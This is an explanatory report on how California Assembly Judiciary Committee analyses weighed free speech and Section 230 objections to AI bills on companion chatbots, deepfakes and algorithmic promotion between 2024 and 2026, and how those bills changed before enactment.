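# Free speech and Section 230 in the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's analyses of AI bills

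## The committee, its analyses and the law they apply

The Judiciary Committee of the California Assembly, the state legislature's lower house, has twelve members and hears bills that change who can sue whom and for what. Before each hearing, its lawyers publish a staff analysis that summarizes the bill, sets out existing law, gives their own comments and reports the arguments of supporters and opponents. Between 2024 and 2026, the committee considered bills on companion chatbots, sexual deepfakes, training data and automated decisions about jobs and housing. Bills like these repeatedly raise the questions of whether they violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech and whether they conflict with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from much of the liability for what their users post. Courts can block an enacted law on either ground.

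Bills that start in the Assembly are labeled AB, and those that start in the Senate are labeled SB. A "chaptered" bill has become law.

### Why AI bills come here

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Welcome to the Committee on Judiciary* page lists its primary jurisdictions as family law, product liability, tort liability, the Civil Code and the Evidence Code. The list does not mention artificial intelligence, and an AI bill usually comes to the committee because of how it would be enforced. A bill that lets an injured user sue a chatbot company (a private right of action), or exposes the company to civil penalties, creates liability, which falls within the committee's jurisdiction. The committee also handles civil rights. Its *2025 Bill Summary* (2025) lists two chatbot bills under "Liability and Related Matters" and puts deepfake pornography under "Personal Rights". An amendment can also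 take a bill out of the committee's jurisdiction, as happened to SB 414, a bill on charter schools, when its liability exemption was deleted.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee covers personal data, information technology and consumer protection, so many AI bills go to both it and the Judiciary Committee. The bill-tracking service Plural Policy records that AB 1064, on AI products for children, went to the two committees on March 10, 2025, and each published its own analysis the following month. AB 1609, a 2026 bill on customer service chatbots, passed Privacy by 9 votes to 4 and Judiciary by 9 to 3, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). It became law that September. Privacy usually considers bills first, but a 2025 bill on rental cars was on Judiciary's agenda a week before it was on Privacy's.

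It is therefore easy to attribute an analysis to the wrong committee. The Senate has its own Judiciary Committee, which analyses many of the same bills, and later analyses often quote earlier ones. The Assembly's Privacy and Judiciary committees also share members, including Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs Privacy and wrote AB 1064 and several other AI bills. The safest way to identify an Assembly Judiciary analysis is to check the document for the committee's name at the top and, on the last line, the name of the lawyer who prepared it, followed by "JUD."

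According to the 2025 summary, the Legislature assigned the committee 306 bills that year, 195 from the Assembly and 111 from the Senate. Of these, 157 were chaptered or adopted and the governor vetoed 17. In November, 105 were still in other parts of the Legislature and 18 were still in the committee. One bill had failed in the committee and 8 had died elsewhere. The table gives a total of zero for bills that failed in the committee, but the figures add up to 306 only if the one bill is counted. The summary lists five lawyers on the staff, or about sixty bills for each.

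These were the main AI bills on the list:

| Bill | Subject | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously | Law |
| AB 621 | Liability for deepfake pornography | Law |
| AB 853 | Labels and origin data for AI-generated content | Law |
| SB 53 | Safety disclosures by large AI developers | Law |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Law |
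| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots and children | Vetoed |
| SB 11 | Warnings on tools that make digital replicas of people | Vetoed |
| SB 771 | Social media platforms and civil rights violations | Vetoed |
| AB 1018 | Automated decisions about individuals | Senate inactive file |
| SB 69 | AI expertise in the Attorney General's office | Held in Assembly Appropriations |
| SB 420 | High-risk automated decision systems | In Assembly Privacy |

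The index also includes AB 412, on copyrighted works in training data, and SB 7, on automated decisions in the workplace. The listed bills were all assigned to the committee, but not all of them had a hearing there. SB 420, for example, was still in the Privacy Committee. The committee voted down only one bill all year, so its influence on AI legislation has to be sought mostly in amendments.

### How to read an analysis

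The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) is a typical analysis. The bill deals with companion chatbots, AI systems with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The heading gives the hearing date, July 15, 2025, and the version of the bill under review, "As Amended July 3, 2025". The version matters because the bill's author may amend it again later, and a criticism in the analysis may then concern wording that is no longer in the bill.

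The "key issues" come next, phrased as questions for the members. A synopsis of about a page follows, covering the problem, the bill's main provisions, its supporters and opponents, and the vote in the previous committee. A numbered summary describes each provision in turn. The section on existing law can give an early sign of constitutional problems. In that section of the SB 243 analysis, staff noted that courts had blocked two of the California internet laws listed there.

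The comments contain the staff's own views, along with long quotations from the author's statement and material drawn from the Privacy committee's research. The passage headed "Constitutional concerns" covers free speech. "Arguments in Support" and "Arguments in Opposition" follow the comments and consist largely of extracts from letters. The analysis then lists the organizations that registered a position.

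Claims in those letters can easily be mistaken for the committee's own. The SB 243 analysis, for example, includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's claim that a limit on chatbots' reward schemes "would be subject to strict scrutiny", the hardest constitutional test. Staff did not discuss the reward provision in their constitutional comments, so the analysis doesn't show whether they agreed.

The lists of positions also have gaps. Under the Assembly Judiciary Committee's rules for the 2025–26 session, staff only have to note letters that arrive through the committee's website at least seven days before the hearing and clearly support or oppose the current version of the bill. An unlisted organization may still have had a view, or have sent it somewhere else.

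An analysis is advisory, so when staff suggest changes, often with the phrase "the author may wish to", the author may decline. Negotiations often end before the hearing starts. In a hearing from an earlier session that the news organization CalMatters transcribed, the author of a bill on sexual assault victims began by "accepting the amendments as proposed in the analysis". To pass, a bill needs votes from a majority of the committee's full membership, which is seven of twelve, so a tie defeats it. Committee amendments need only a majority of the members present and voting.

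The timetable limits how much members can do with the legal argument. The public generally sees the analysis one working day before the hearing, and an agenda can be long. The one for April 29, 2025 had 34 items, including AB 853, AB 1018 and AB 1064. Each side gets two main witnesses, who speak for about two minutes each. This leaves little time to argue about the First Amendment, so most of that argument is made in writing.

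In *AB 1709 Lowenthal* (2026), an analysis of a bill to keep children under 16 off platforms with addictive feeds, Assembly Judiciary Committee staff wrote that "a Committee analysis can never predict the holding of a court", but concluded that the bill would likely survive a First Amendment challenge. The bill concerns social media rather than AI, but the analysis has one of the committee's clearest explanations of the free speech tests.

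### The speech tests

A court first asks whether a rule is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. If it is, the court presumes the rule unconstitutional and applies strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The AB 1709 analysis gives the example of *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on violent video games for minors. The law was content-based because it covered only games with violent content.

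A content-neutral rule regulates how people communicate, regardless of what they say. It faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to have a substantial interest and to restrict no more speech than necessary. One statute can contain both content-based and content-neutral rules. Assembly Judiciary Committee staff describe a 2025 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, on a state law about minors' social media accounts. The court held that the law's ban on showing minors the "likes" on posts was content-based and failed scrutiny, but that its requirement that minors' accounts start out private was content-neutral and survived.

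The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a court finds the law content-neutral, and on which court decides. Staff thought AB 1709 was content-neutral partly because the Eleventh Circuit had upheld a similar Florida law in November 2025. That ruling supports their view but does not bind judges in California.

The First Amendment also limits compelled speech, a legal requirement to say or publish something. Forcing a company to speak changes the content of what it says, so strict scrutiny may apply too. The Ninth Circuit applied it in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) and blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate controversial speech.

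Ordinary product labels could fail that test, so courts judge them under the more lenient Zauderer standard. It is named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed the state to require the missing information. A required disclosure must be factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Staff expected courts to use this standard for SB 243's notice that a chatbot is not human.

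The word "uncontroversial" causes most of the difficulty. AB 56, a 2025 law, requires social media platforms to show minors a warning about mental health harms for at least ten seconds on their first visit of the day. Supporters compare it to a warning about carcinogens. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, a letter to the governor for the trade association NetChoice, Lilly (2025) rejected the comparison and called the required assessments "unscientific". If a court agrees that the science is in dispute, the state may be unable to rely on the easier test. It is much harder to dispute that a chatbot is software.

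### Section 230 and preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which the US Constitution makes supreme. Sometimes Congress displaces state law expressly, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. In other cases, a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one, or that Congress meant federal law alone to govern the whole subject. A federal statute can preempt a state law even if the state law satisfies the First Amendment, though Congress can always amend the statute.

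Section 230 dates from 1996. Under subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" shall be "treated as the ..." of information "provided by another information content provider". If a diner posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, for example, the restaurant can sue the diner but cannot sue the review site as the publisher of the diner's words.

The protection covers only information that comes from somebody else. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service that helps to create harmful material can lose its protection for that material. For recommendation algorithms and AI-generated text, the hard question is how much a service can contribute before it loses the protection.

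Subsection (e)(3) lets states enforce laws consistent with Section 230 but bars liability under any state or local law that is "inconsistent with this section". Opponents of a state bill can therefore argue from the text that Section 230 preempts it. The *Veto Request* (2025) from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, made this argument against SB 771, on the ground that the bill imposed liability for content that came solely from third parties.

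### Who makes the arguments

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a nonprofit that defends civil liberties in digital technology. It often takes the same position as the industry, for different reasons. In its letter on SB 243, EFF argued section by section, almost entirely on First Amendment grounds. On AB 1709, it signed a joint letter with LGBT organizations about young people's right to speak and to find information online.

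TechNet describes itself as a "national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives". It leads lobbying coalitions with the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a large general business group. Their letters tend to focus on cost, vague definitions and enforcement. On SB 243, the coalition objected especially to private lawsuits and preferred enforcement by the Attorney General. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), addressed to the Privacy committee, called that bill's requirements "vastly infeasible and onerous". The coalitions also raise federal law when it helps their case. TechNet's *SB 771 (Stern)* (2025) warned of conflicts with "longstanding internet law" and of liability in the billions.

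NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and X, is best known for suing states over internet laws, and it enters the committee's work mainly through those lawsuits. The 2025 ruling on "likes" and a 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on online services that children are likely to use, both came from NetChoice cases. Staff had to discuss both rulings in the AB 1709 analysis because a court would apply them as precedents. Other groups also cite NetChoice rulings. In an April 2025 statement, the Computer & Communications Industry Association cited an earlier one to argue against AB 56 (CCIA (2025)).

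NetChoice's direct lobbying on AI bills is harder to find in the committee's papers. It registered against AB 1709, but it is not among the five registered opponents of SB 243, which were the Chamber, TechNet, EFF, CCIA and the Civil Justice Association of California. Its veto letter of September 29, 2025 covered five bills, including two AI bills, AB 1064 and SB 7, but not SB 243. On AB 1064, Lilly objected that a rule about chatbots' factual accuracy would make the government the judge of what is true. The governor vetoed both AI bills, but the letter could not have affected the committee's analysis or the text because the Legislature had already passed the bills when it was sent.

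## Chatbot bills: which rules restrict or compel speech

SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's 2025 bill on companion chatbots, both restricted and compelled speech. It limited what a chatbot could do or say to keep a user talking, and it required the operator (the company offering the chatbot) to show notices and report to the state. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), reviewed the July 3 text for the July 15 hearing. EFF and the committee's staff saw free speech problems in different parts of that text.

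### EFF's objections to SB 243

EFF objected to three provisions. One required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Padilla wanted to prevent compulsive use and described companion chatbots as "uniquely addictive". EFF wanted courts to apply strict scrutiny and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify the rule. It also criticized the rule for covering every user, including adults.

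This objection is stronger against the rule on encouraging users to stay than against the limit on the timing of rewards. The timing limit applies whatever the chatbot says, so a court might see it as a content-neutral rule about product design. The encouragement rule depends on the chatbot's message, since "don't go yet" could break it but "good night" could not. The timing limit could still be vulnerable, because the Ninth Circuit found California's ban on showing minors "likes" to be content-based.

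EFF also objected to the bill's rule that a chatbot could not engage with users unless the operator had a protocol for responding to suicidal statements. EFF argued that this regulated speech by its content. It accepted that the government probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but argued that the rule was not precise enough. The protocol had to include a referral to a crisis service, but EFF said the words "including, but not limited to" left operators unsure what else they needed to avoid liability.

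Finally, EFF objected to a required warning that chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. EFF said the warning assumed that all companion chatbots were risky, when the risk depends on their programming and training data. The words "may" and "some" make the warning hard to call false. But a judgment about suitability is easier to dispute than the statement that a chatbot is not human, so the warning may be too controversial to meet the Zauderer standard.

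### The staff's reasoning

The staff's constitutional comments did not address any of these three provisions. They dealt with the annual reports and the "not human" notices.

Each operator would have had to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it detected suicidal ideation in users' conversations and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself. Although the reports would not have identified users, staff thought they resembled the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

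The law in that case, AB 587, made companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, misinformation and extremism. In the staff's account, the court applied strict scrutiny because the reports were content-based and not commercial speech, and the law failed that test because the state could have pursued its aims in less burdensome ways.

SB 243 would likewise have required companies to identify speech on a given subject and report counts of it. Staff added that a court might see this requirement as a burden on operators' editorial decisions about what chatbots should say in sensitive conversations.

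Assembly Committee on Judiciary staff then said SB 243 might still survive because its reports were narrower and less frequent than those under AB 587. This distinction is weak, since AB 587 required reports only twice a year, and a report's subject can trigger strict scrutiny however short the report is. Staff also noted that SB 243 dealt with suicide risk, not political expression, and that the state's interest was clearly compelling. EFF had largely conceded that the interest was compelling. But strict scrutiny also requires narrow tailoring, and AB 587 failed that requirement.

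The state has a reasonable argument that SB 243 requires companies to report facts about their products. A company that reports how often its chatbot brought up suicide is giving such a fact, much as a carmaker might report brake failures. The bill did not make operators adopt a speech policy or define controversial categories, whereas a company that has to explain what it considers extremism must take a position on a contested subject. The carmaker comparison is imperfect, because someone still has to decide which messages count as suicidal ideation.

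Staff did not predict who would win. They suggested that Padilla consider tailoring the reports more closely and noted that he was interested in doing so.

Staff were more confident about the notices. The July text required a chatbot to disclose that it was not human at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours during it. Staff thought the notice fit Zauderer because it was factual and the state had a substantial interest in preventing confusion, especially among vulnerable users, though the frequency might draw some scrutiny. They also called the notice "content-neutral", which is imprecise because the state was dictating a message. Their conclusion doesn't need that label, since courts apply Zauderer to this kind of compelled statement.

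### What changed before SB 243 became law

The changes below all came between July 3 and October 13, 2025, when the governor signed SB 243. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of Padilla's follow-up bill, summarizes the resulting law.

| Provision | Text of July 3, 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | No such rule |
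| Annual report | Counts of users' suicidal ideation and of times the chatbot raised the subject | From July 2027, the number of crisis referrals and information about protective measures |
| "Not human" notice | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For everyone, only if a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, an AI disclosure and a reminder every three hours |
| Suicide protocol | A protocol for responding to users' statements | A protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content |
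| Warning about minors | Required | Required |
| Independent audits | Required, with a public summary | No such rule |
| Private lawsuits | For injured users: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Same damages |
| Sexual content | No such rule | For known minors, reasonable measures against explicit images and statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct |

Only the change to the annual report has a documented link to a speech objection. Staff raised *X Corp.*, and Padilla expressed interest in narrowing the provision to fit that ruling. The final text replaced the count of suicidal statements with a count of operators' own referrals.

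The practical difference may be small. An operator's protocol must provide a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so the number of referrals could be close to the number of statements detected. And although the amendment removed one similarity to *X Corp.*, it added another by requiring operators to report their protocols for detecting and preventing suicidal ideation. AB 587 similarly required companies to report how they handled particular kinds of speech.

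EFF objected to the reward rule, and the rule was later dropped, but the record doesn't show that the objection was the reason. The industry coalition led by TechNet and the Chamber had separately complained that the bill was too broad. The narrowing of the notices is consistent with both the staff's concern about their frequency and the coalition's complaint that they were onerous. TechNet later gave reasons unrelated to speech for the removal of the audits. In a letter in the SB 1119 record that CalMatters (2026) compiled, it said legislators removed them after the industry showed how much they would cost and how much proprietary information they might expose.

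The suicide protocol changed in the opposite way from what EFF had requested. The July text covered how an operator responds to a user, while the enacted law requires the operator to prevent a category of output, which makes it look more like a content-based restriction. The law also keeps the phrase "including, but not limited to". Staff had not examined the protocol, and the rule on sexual content was not in the version they reviewed.

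The right to sue remained, although the coalition had warned of lawsuits over trivial violations, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice. Staff answered that a user would need a real injury, such as a worsened mental health condition, and could not sue over a missing notice alone.

### AB 1064 and the video game precedent

AB 1064 went further than SB 243. The version that reached the governor would have barred operators from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, including encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or illegal activity, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

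An operator challenging such a law would probably begin with *Brown*, the video game case. The Supreme Court held that children have their own free speech rights, and that a state cannot create a new category of unprotected speech just because the audience is young. It also found that studies linking violent games to aggression did not show that the games caused it. AB 1064 also singled out speech to children by subject, and much of the argument for it rested on a small number of terrible incidents.

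California could have pointed out that states can already restrict sexual material for minors, and that a chatbot urging a particular child to hurt herself is different from a game that depicts violence to everyone who buys it. These arguments are strongest for the gravest items on the list. They are weaker for the "foreseeably capable" standard, because almost any general chatbot might produce a forbidden sentence if a user tried hard enough. The safest way for an operator to comply would have been to exclude minors altogether, which would also have cut them off from lawful speech.

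The governor vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, he warned that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. He did not rely on the First Amendment. He promised to work on a new bill the following year.

### What the SB 1119 analysis left out

That bill was SB 1119, which Padilla later co-wrote with Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. A parallel bill, AB 2023, began in the Assembly. SB 1119 required age checks, risk assessments, parental controls and audits, and it listed things a chatbot must not say or do with a child. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it 10 to 1.

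The staff's constitutional comment, in the analysis for June 16, 2026, is a single paragraph about compelled speech. It concludes that the notices, prompts and disclosures to children and parents would probably pass Zauderer. Much of the wording comes from the 2025 paragraph on SB 243's notices. That reasoning suits a reminder that a chatbot is an AI, but it applies less well to an alert telling a parent that a child may be at risk, because the alert is a judgment about the child rather than a fact about the product.

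Assembly Committee on Judiciary staff did not discuss whether the state may limit what a chatbot says to a child. This is a serious gap because *Zauderer*, which covers only disclosures that the state requires, cannot justify such limits. The June 17 text of the parallel bill, in CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026), lists ten kinds of forbidden conduct, including claiming to be conscious, discouraging a child from taking breaks and giving "excessively sycophantic" responses. Most can be identified only by reading what the chatbot said. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, these rules are likely to be content-based and to face the same problems as the law in *Brown*.

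The comment also left out age verification. SB 1119 let an operator either determine users' ages or apply most of the children's protections to everyone. Age checks can burden adults who want to read or talk anonymously, and the alternative would limit adults' conversations to what the state allows for children. The bill reduced the burden of age checks by relying on the Digital Age Assurance Act, under which operating systems will send apps a user's age bracket from 2027. A court would want to consider that, and staff could have raised it.

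The number of chatbots the law covers also affects the constitutional question. In both analyses, Judiciary staff contrasted companion bots such as Replika and Character.AI with general-purpose models like ChatGPT. The Assembly Privacy Committee wrote in July 2026 that general-purpose models can also be companion chatbots, and TechNet read the definition the same way. The enacted bill is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. If the broader reading is right, the law covers homework help and political discussion as well as simulated friendship, and the state will find it harder to show that the law is narrowly tailored. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, which AB 1609 covers.

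### Two accounts of *NetChoice v. Bonta*

The June analysis also describes the Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling on the California Age-Appropriate Design Code. According to staff, the trial and appeals courts blocked the law because its requirements for age estimation, impact assessments and design justifications were content-based and failed strict scrutiny. If so, SB 1119 was clearly vulnerable to the same challenge, since it also had age checks, risk assessments and design rules. Yet staff did not apply the ruling to the bill in their constitutional comment on the next page.

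The Senate Judiciary Committee had described the ruling differently in April. It wrote in its analysis, also in the record at CalMatters, that courts had blocked parts of the law on First Amendment and vagueness grounds. But it added that the Ninth Circuit had rejected a facial challenge (one to the whole law) claiming that the law was an impermissible content-based restriction.

These accounts conflict on the point that matters most for SB 1119. The Senate committee's account is more specific. It separates the grounds for the ruling and cites the pages of the opinion on vagueness. The Assembly account may be unreliable, particularly where it implies that the court rejected the entire law as content-based.

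In the Senate committee's view, a vague rule may be a bigger risk than an age check. The committee approved of SB 1119's advertising limits because they were clear prohibitions that did not depend on a subjective judgment about harm to a child. Other parts of the bill are less clear. Industry groups asked how a company could predict "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child" when the term covers everyone under 18.

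### Whether chatbot output is speech

The Assembly Privacy Committee addressed the question that Judiciary staff had skipped. In their July 1 analysis, Privacy staff argued that a language model generates text one piece at a time rather than delivering a message that a human wrote in advance. They cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms moderate content. Barrett suggested that constitutional protection might weaken as people leave more of the choices to an AI system. Staff also adopted a line from the law professor Cass Sunstein: "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped."

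They also relied on a Florida lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge rejected the company's First Amendment defense and let the case continue as a product liability claim. The case has since settled. The ruling is useful support for the state, but a trial judge issued it early in the case, and it does not bind courts in California.

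The argument is weak because people have rights in this exchange even if software does not. Sunstein himself warned that restricting an AI's speech might violate the rights of human beings. Users may have a right to hear what a chatbot says, and operators often design a companion's personality in some detail. Privacy staff quoted an article by Eugene Volokh and co-authors to support the point that AI programs have no self to express, but the article leans toward protecting AI output because of the rights of the people who create and use these systems.

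Judiciary staff had started from a different premise in 2025, when they worried that SB 243's reports might burden operators' editorial decisions about what chatbots say. If the Privacy committee is right, the state has much more freedom to restrict a chatbot's output. The notices and reports would still raise a compelled speech question, because they require the company itself to speak.

Privacy staff also offered a narrower defense, that SB 1119 mostly covered "abhorrent content" that would expose a human adult to liability for saying it to a child. That is plausible for encouraging suicide or for sexual abuse material, but it doesn't describe the whole list, because an adult can lawfully flatter a child or suggest that she come back often.

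### The final version of SB 1119

The list of forbidden conduct grew after the Judiciary Committee's review. By August 17 it had fifteen items, including expressing romantic interest in a child and expressing an emotional attachment. The August 28 amendments removed emotional attachment, leaving fourteen. They also deleted a general duty to prevent unreasonable risks to minors and a default ban on children giving a chatbot custom instructions.

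The rule on sycophancy changed after a speech objection. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told the Privacy committee that the rule was too vague, would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. Privacy staff suggested that the author clarify the definition. By August 17 the bill instead prohibited "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The new wording is plainer, but operators still have to guess how much praise is disproportionate.

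Other amendments responded to complaints about cost and duplication. The final law deletes SB 243's separate rules for known minors, which TechNet had said would conflict with the new ones. It delays the first audits until at least 2029 and exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032. It also drops punitive damages.

The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 69 votes to 4 on August 31, 2026, a day after AB 2023 moved to the inactive file at Padilla's request. SB 1119 became law on September 10, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over violations of several provisions, including the one that lists statements a chatbot must not make. Operators need only take "reasonable measures" to prevent those statements,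 so a single prohibited statement does not automatically break the law. A child suing over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress.

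## Deepfakes, algorithms and Section 230

The chatbot bills regulate the output of a company's own product. On social media, users make most of the content, and Section 230, a federal law, generally prevents states from holding platforms responsible for it. California legislators have tried to get around that protection by ordering platforms to remove election deepfakes and by treating algorithmic promotion as the platform's own conduct. Section 230 may also determine who is legally responsible for text that an AI system generates.

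### Election deepfakes

Assemblymember Marc Berman's 2024 bill, AB 2655, applied to platforms with more than a million users in California. Starting 120 days before an election, the platforms had to block certain deceptive fakes of candidates and officials, label others and give residents a way to report them. Candidates, election officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to enforce the law, which exempted satire and parody.

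The platforms' most practical objection was that they often can't tell what is fake. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) requested a veto, saying the bill wrongly assumed that platforms know whether someone has manipulated a post. FIRE expected a flood of complaints, many of them attempts to silence political opponents, and predicted that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid lawsuits. It also argued that platforms have a First Amendment right to choose what they host, and that Section 230 preempted the bill.

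Supporters replied that the bill was narrow and the danger was urgent. In *Bill to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes Passes Legislature* (2024), the Office of Assemblymember Berman stressed that the bill applied only close to an election. The timing matters because a fake that spreads two days before a vote can do its damage before anyone corrects it. But this argument addresses only the First Amendment objection, since Section 230 has no exception for elections.

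The Assembly Judiciary Committee published its analysis on April 22, 2024, and approved the bill 9–0 with amendments the next day, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2655* (2024). The vote doesn't show how members weighed the legal objections. Legislators amended the bill five more times after the committee's changes appeared on April 24.

The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2655 (Berman)* (2024) describes an April 1 version of the bill that required platforms to use the best available tools to detect and block deceptive content. By August, platforms had to remove a post only if someone complained about it. The enacted law gave them up to 72 hours and required removal only if they knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the post met the legal definition. These changes partly answered the objection that platforms can't know what is fake, but they didn't resolve the conflict with Section 230,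 because the state was still telling platforms which of their users' posts to take down.

### Why the courts blocked both election laws

The governor signed AB 2655 on September 17, 2024, along with AB 2839, which applied to people who distribute election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI-generated parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued the same day. CourtListener's docket for *Kohls v. Bonta* lists the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analyses of both bills among the exhibits to his complaint. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later joined the litigation.

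In August 2025, Judge John Mendez accepted the platforms' argument that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 and struck down the law. He did not decide their First Amendment arguments, Particle News reported in *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban*. AB 2655 did not provide for damages, but Section 230 still applied because it states that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law, and a request for a court order is a cause of action.

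California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case still appears to be pending. The state relies on an old distinction in defamation law between publishers and distributors. A publisher such as a newspaper is liable for what it prints, while a distributor such as a bookstore is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a book is defamatory. Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors. On this view, a state could still require a platform to act once the platform knows about an unlawful post.

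Courts rejected this reading long ago, so California would need the Ninth Circuit to depart from a long line of cases. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man received death threats after an anonymous user posted false advertisements in his name, and AOL failed to remove them promptly when he complained. The Fourth Circuit held that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 barred his claim. The Ninth Circuit likewise treats a decision to withdraw content as a publisher's decision. In briefs supporting the challengers, the Cato Institute (2026) argued that California had misread the history, and FIRE and TechFreedom (2026) defended the preemption ruling.

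AB 2839 failed on free speech grounds. It banned knowingly distributing certain deceptive election communications with malice, generally within 120 days before an election, and it required labels on parody. Judge Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. In the earlier ruling, he found that it restricted speech by its content and that the state had less restrictive options, such as letting people answer false speech with true speech. He also found the label too burdensome even under the lenient Zauderer standard, because the required text was so large that it could fill the screen of a video like Kohls's and obscure the joke.

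AB 502, a 2025 bill, tried to repair AB 2839, but EFF still opposed it. Legislators can shrink a label or define deception more precisely, but any ban on false depictions of candidates still singles out political speech by its content. The problem extends beyond California. In September 2026, a federal judge found that a Montana law on election deepfakes violated the First Amendment, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

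### Sexual deepfakes

California has a stronger legal case for regulating deepfakes that show a real person in a sexual scene without consent. The victim is identifiable, the injury is an invasion of privacy, and the image usually adds nothing to public debate. Since 2020, state law has let victims sue people who create or share these images. AB 621, enacted in 2025, extends liability to businesses that help people create or share them.

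AB 621 mainly targets "nudification" sites, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and the companies that provide services to those sites. California Civil Liberties Advocacy opposed the bill, raising concerns about free speech, platform liability and the scope of enforcement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 621*. The concern about platforms is understandable, because a web host or payment company may have millions of customers and not know what most of them do.

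The enacted law answers this partly through its knowledge requirements. A person who creates and intentionally discloses an image is liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted did not consent. Someone who only passes on an image made by another person is liable only if they actually knew there was no consent. A business is liable if it knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the violation. The law presumes the business responsible if it keeps a deepfake pornography service running for 30 days after receiving evidence about it. A site counts as such a service only if its primary purpose is creating this material, so a general image editor doesn't qualify merely because someone misuses it.

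These limits help with the First Amendment, but they don't remove the Section 230 problem for every supplier. The nudification site makes the image itself, so it can hardly claim that somebody else provided the content, but its web host can. In *GoDaddy v. Toups* (2014), a Texas appeals court held that Section 230 protected a company that hosted "revenge porn" sites, even if the material was illegal. Payment companies are easier for the state to reach, because processing a payment isn't publishing. A federal court in California let claims proceed against platforms that processed payments for illegal casino apps.

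Congress has more freedom than the states to impose duties on platforms because Section 230 doesn't prevent Congress from adding new ones. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, requires platforms to respond to takedown requests for intimate images, including deepfakes, and treats a failure to do so as an unfair or deceptive practice.

### SB 771 and promotion by algorithm

Senator Henry Stern's SB 771 of 2025 would have added penalties for platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue that violated certain civil rights laws or helped someone else violate them. These laws included the Ralph Act, which covers violence and threats motivated by bias, and the Bane Act, which covers interference with people's rights through threats or coercion. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million for an intentional violation and $500,000 for a reckless one, and courts could have doubled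 it if the platform knew or should have known that the victim was a minor. The bill did not require platforms to remove anything.

Two clauses targeted recommendation systems. Under one, deploying an algorithm that relays content "may be considered to be an act of the platform", independent of the content's message. The other deemed a platform to know how its algorithms work, including why they show a post to some users and not others.

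In the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Support and Co-Sponsorship for SB 771 (Stern)* (2025), the sponsors imagined someone who writes flyers threatening to murder LGBTQ residents if they go out to vote and gives them to a friend. The friend finds out where those residents live and delivers the flyers. The sponsors argued that if the friend can be liable, so can a platform that uses its data to deliver the same threat to the same people.

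Assembly Judiciary Committee staff agreed with the sponsors. In passages quoted in that letter, they wrote that SB 771 didn't change what the civil rights laws require and that hateful speech alone would not lead to liability. In their view, Section 230 doesn't protect systems that "intentionally amplify" unlawful conduct. They called the bill "clearly structured to present a strong challenge case" and thought a win could return Section 230 to its original purpose. The committee passed the bill 11 to 0.

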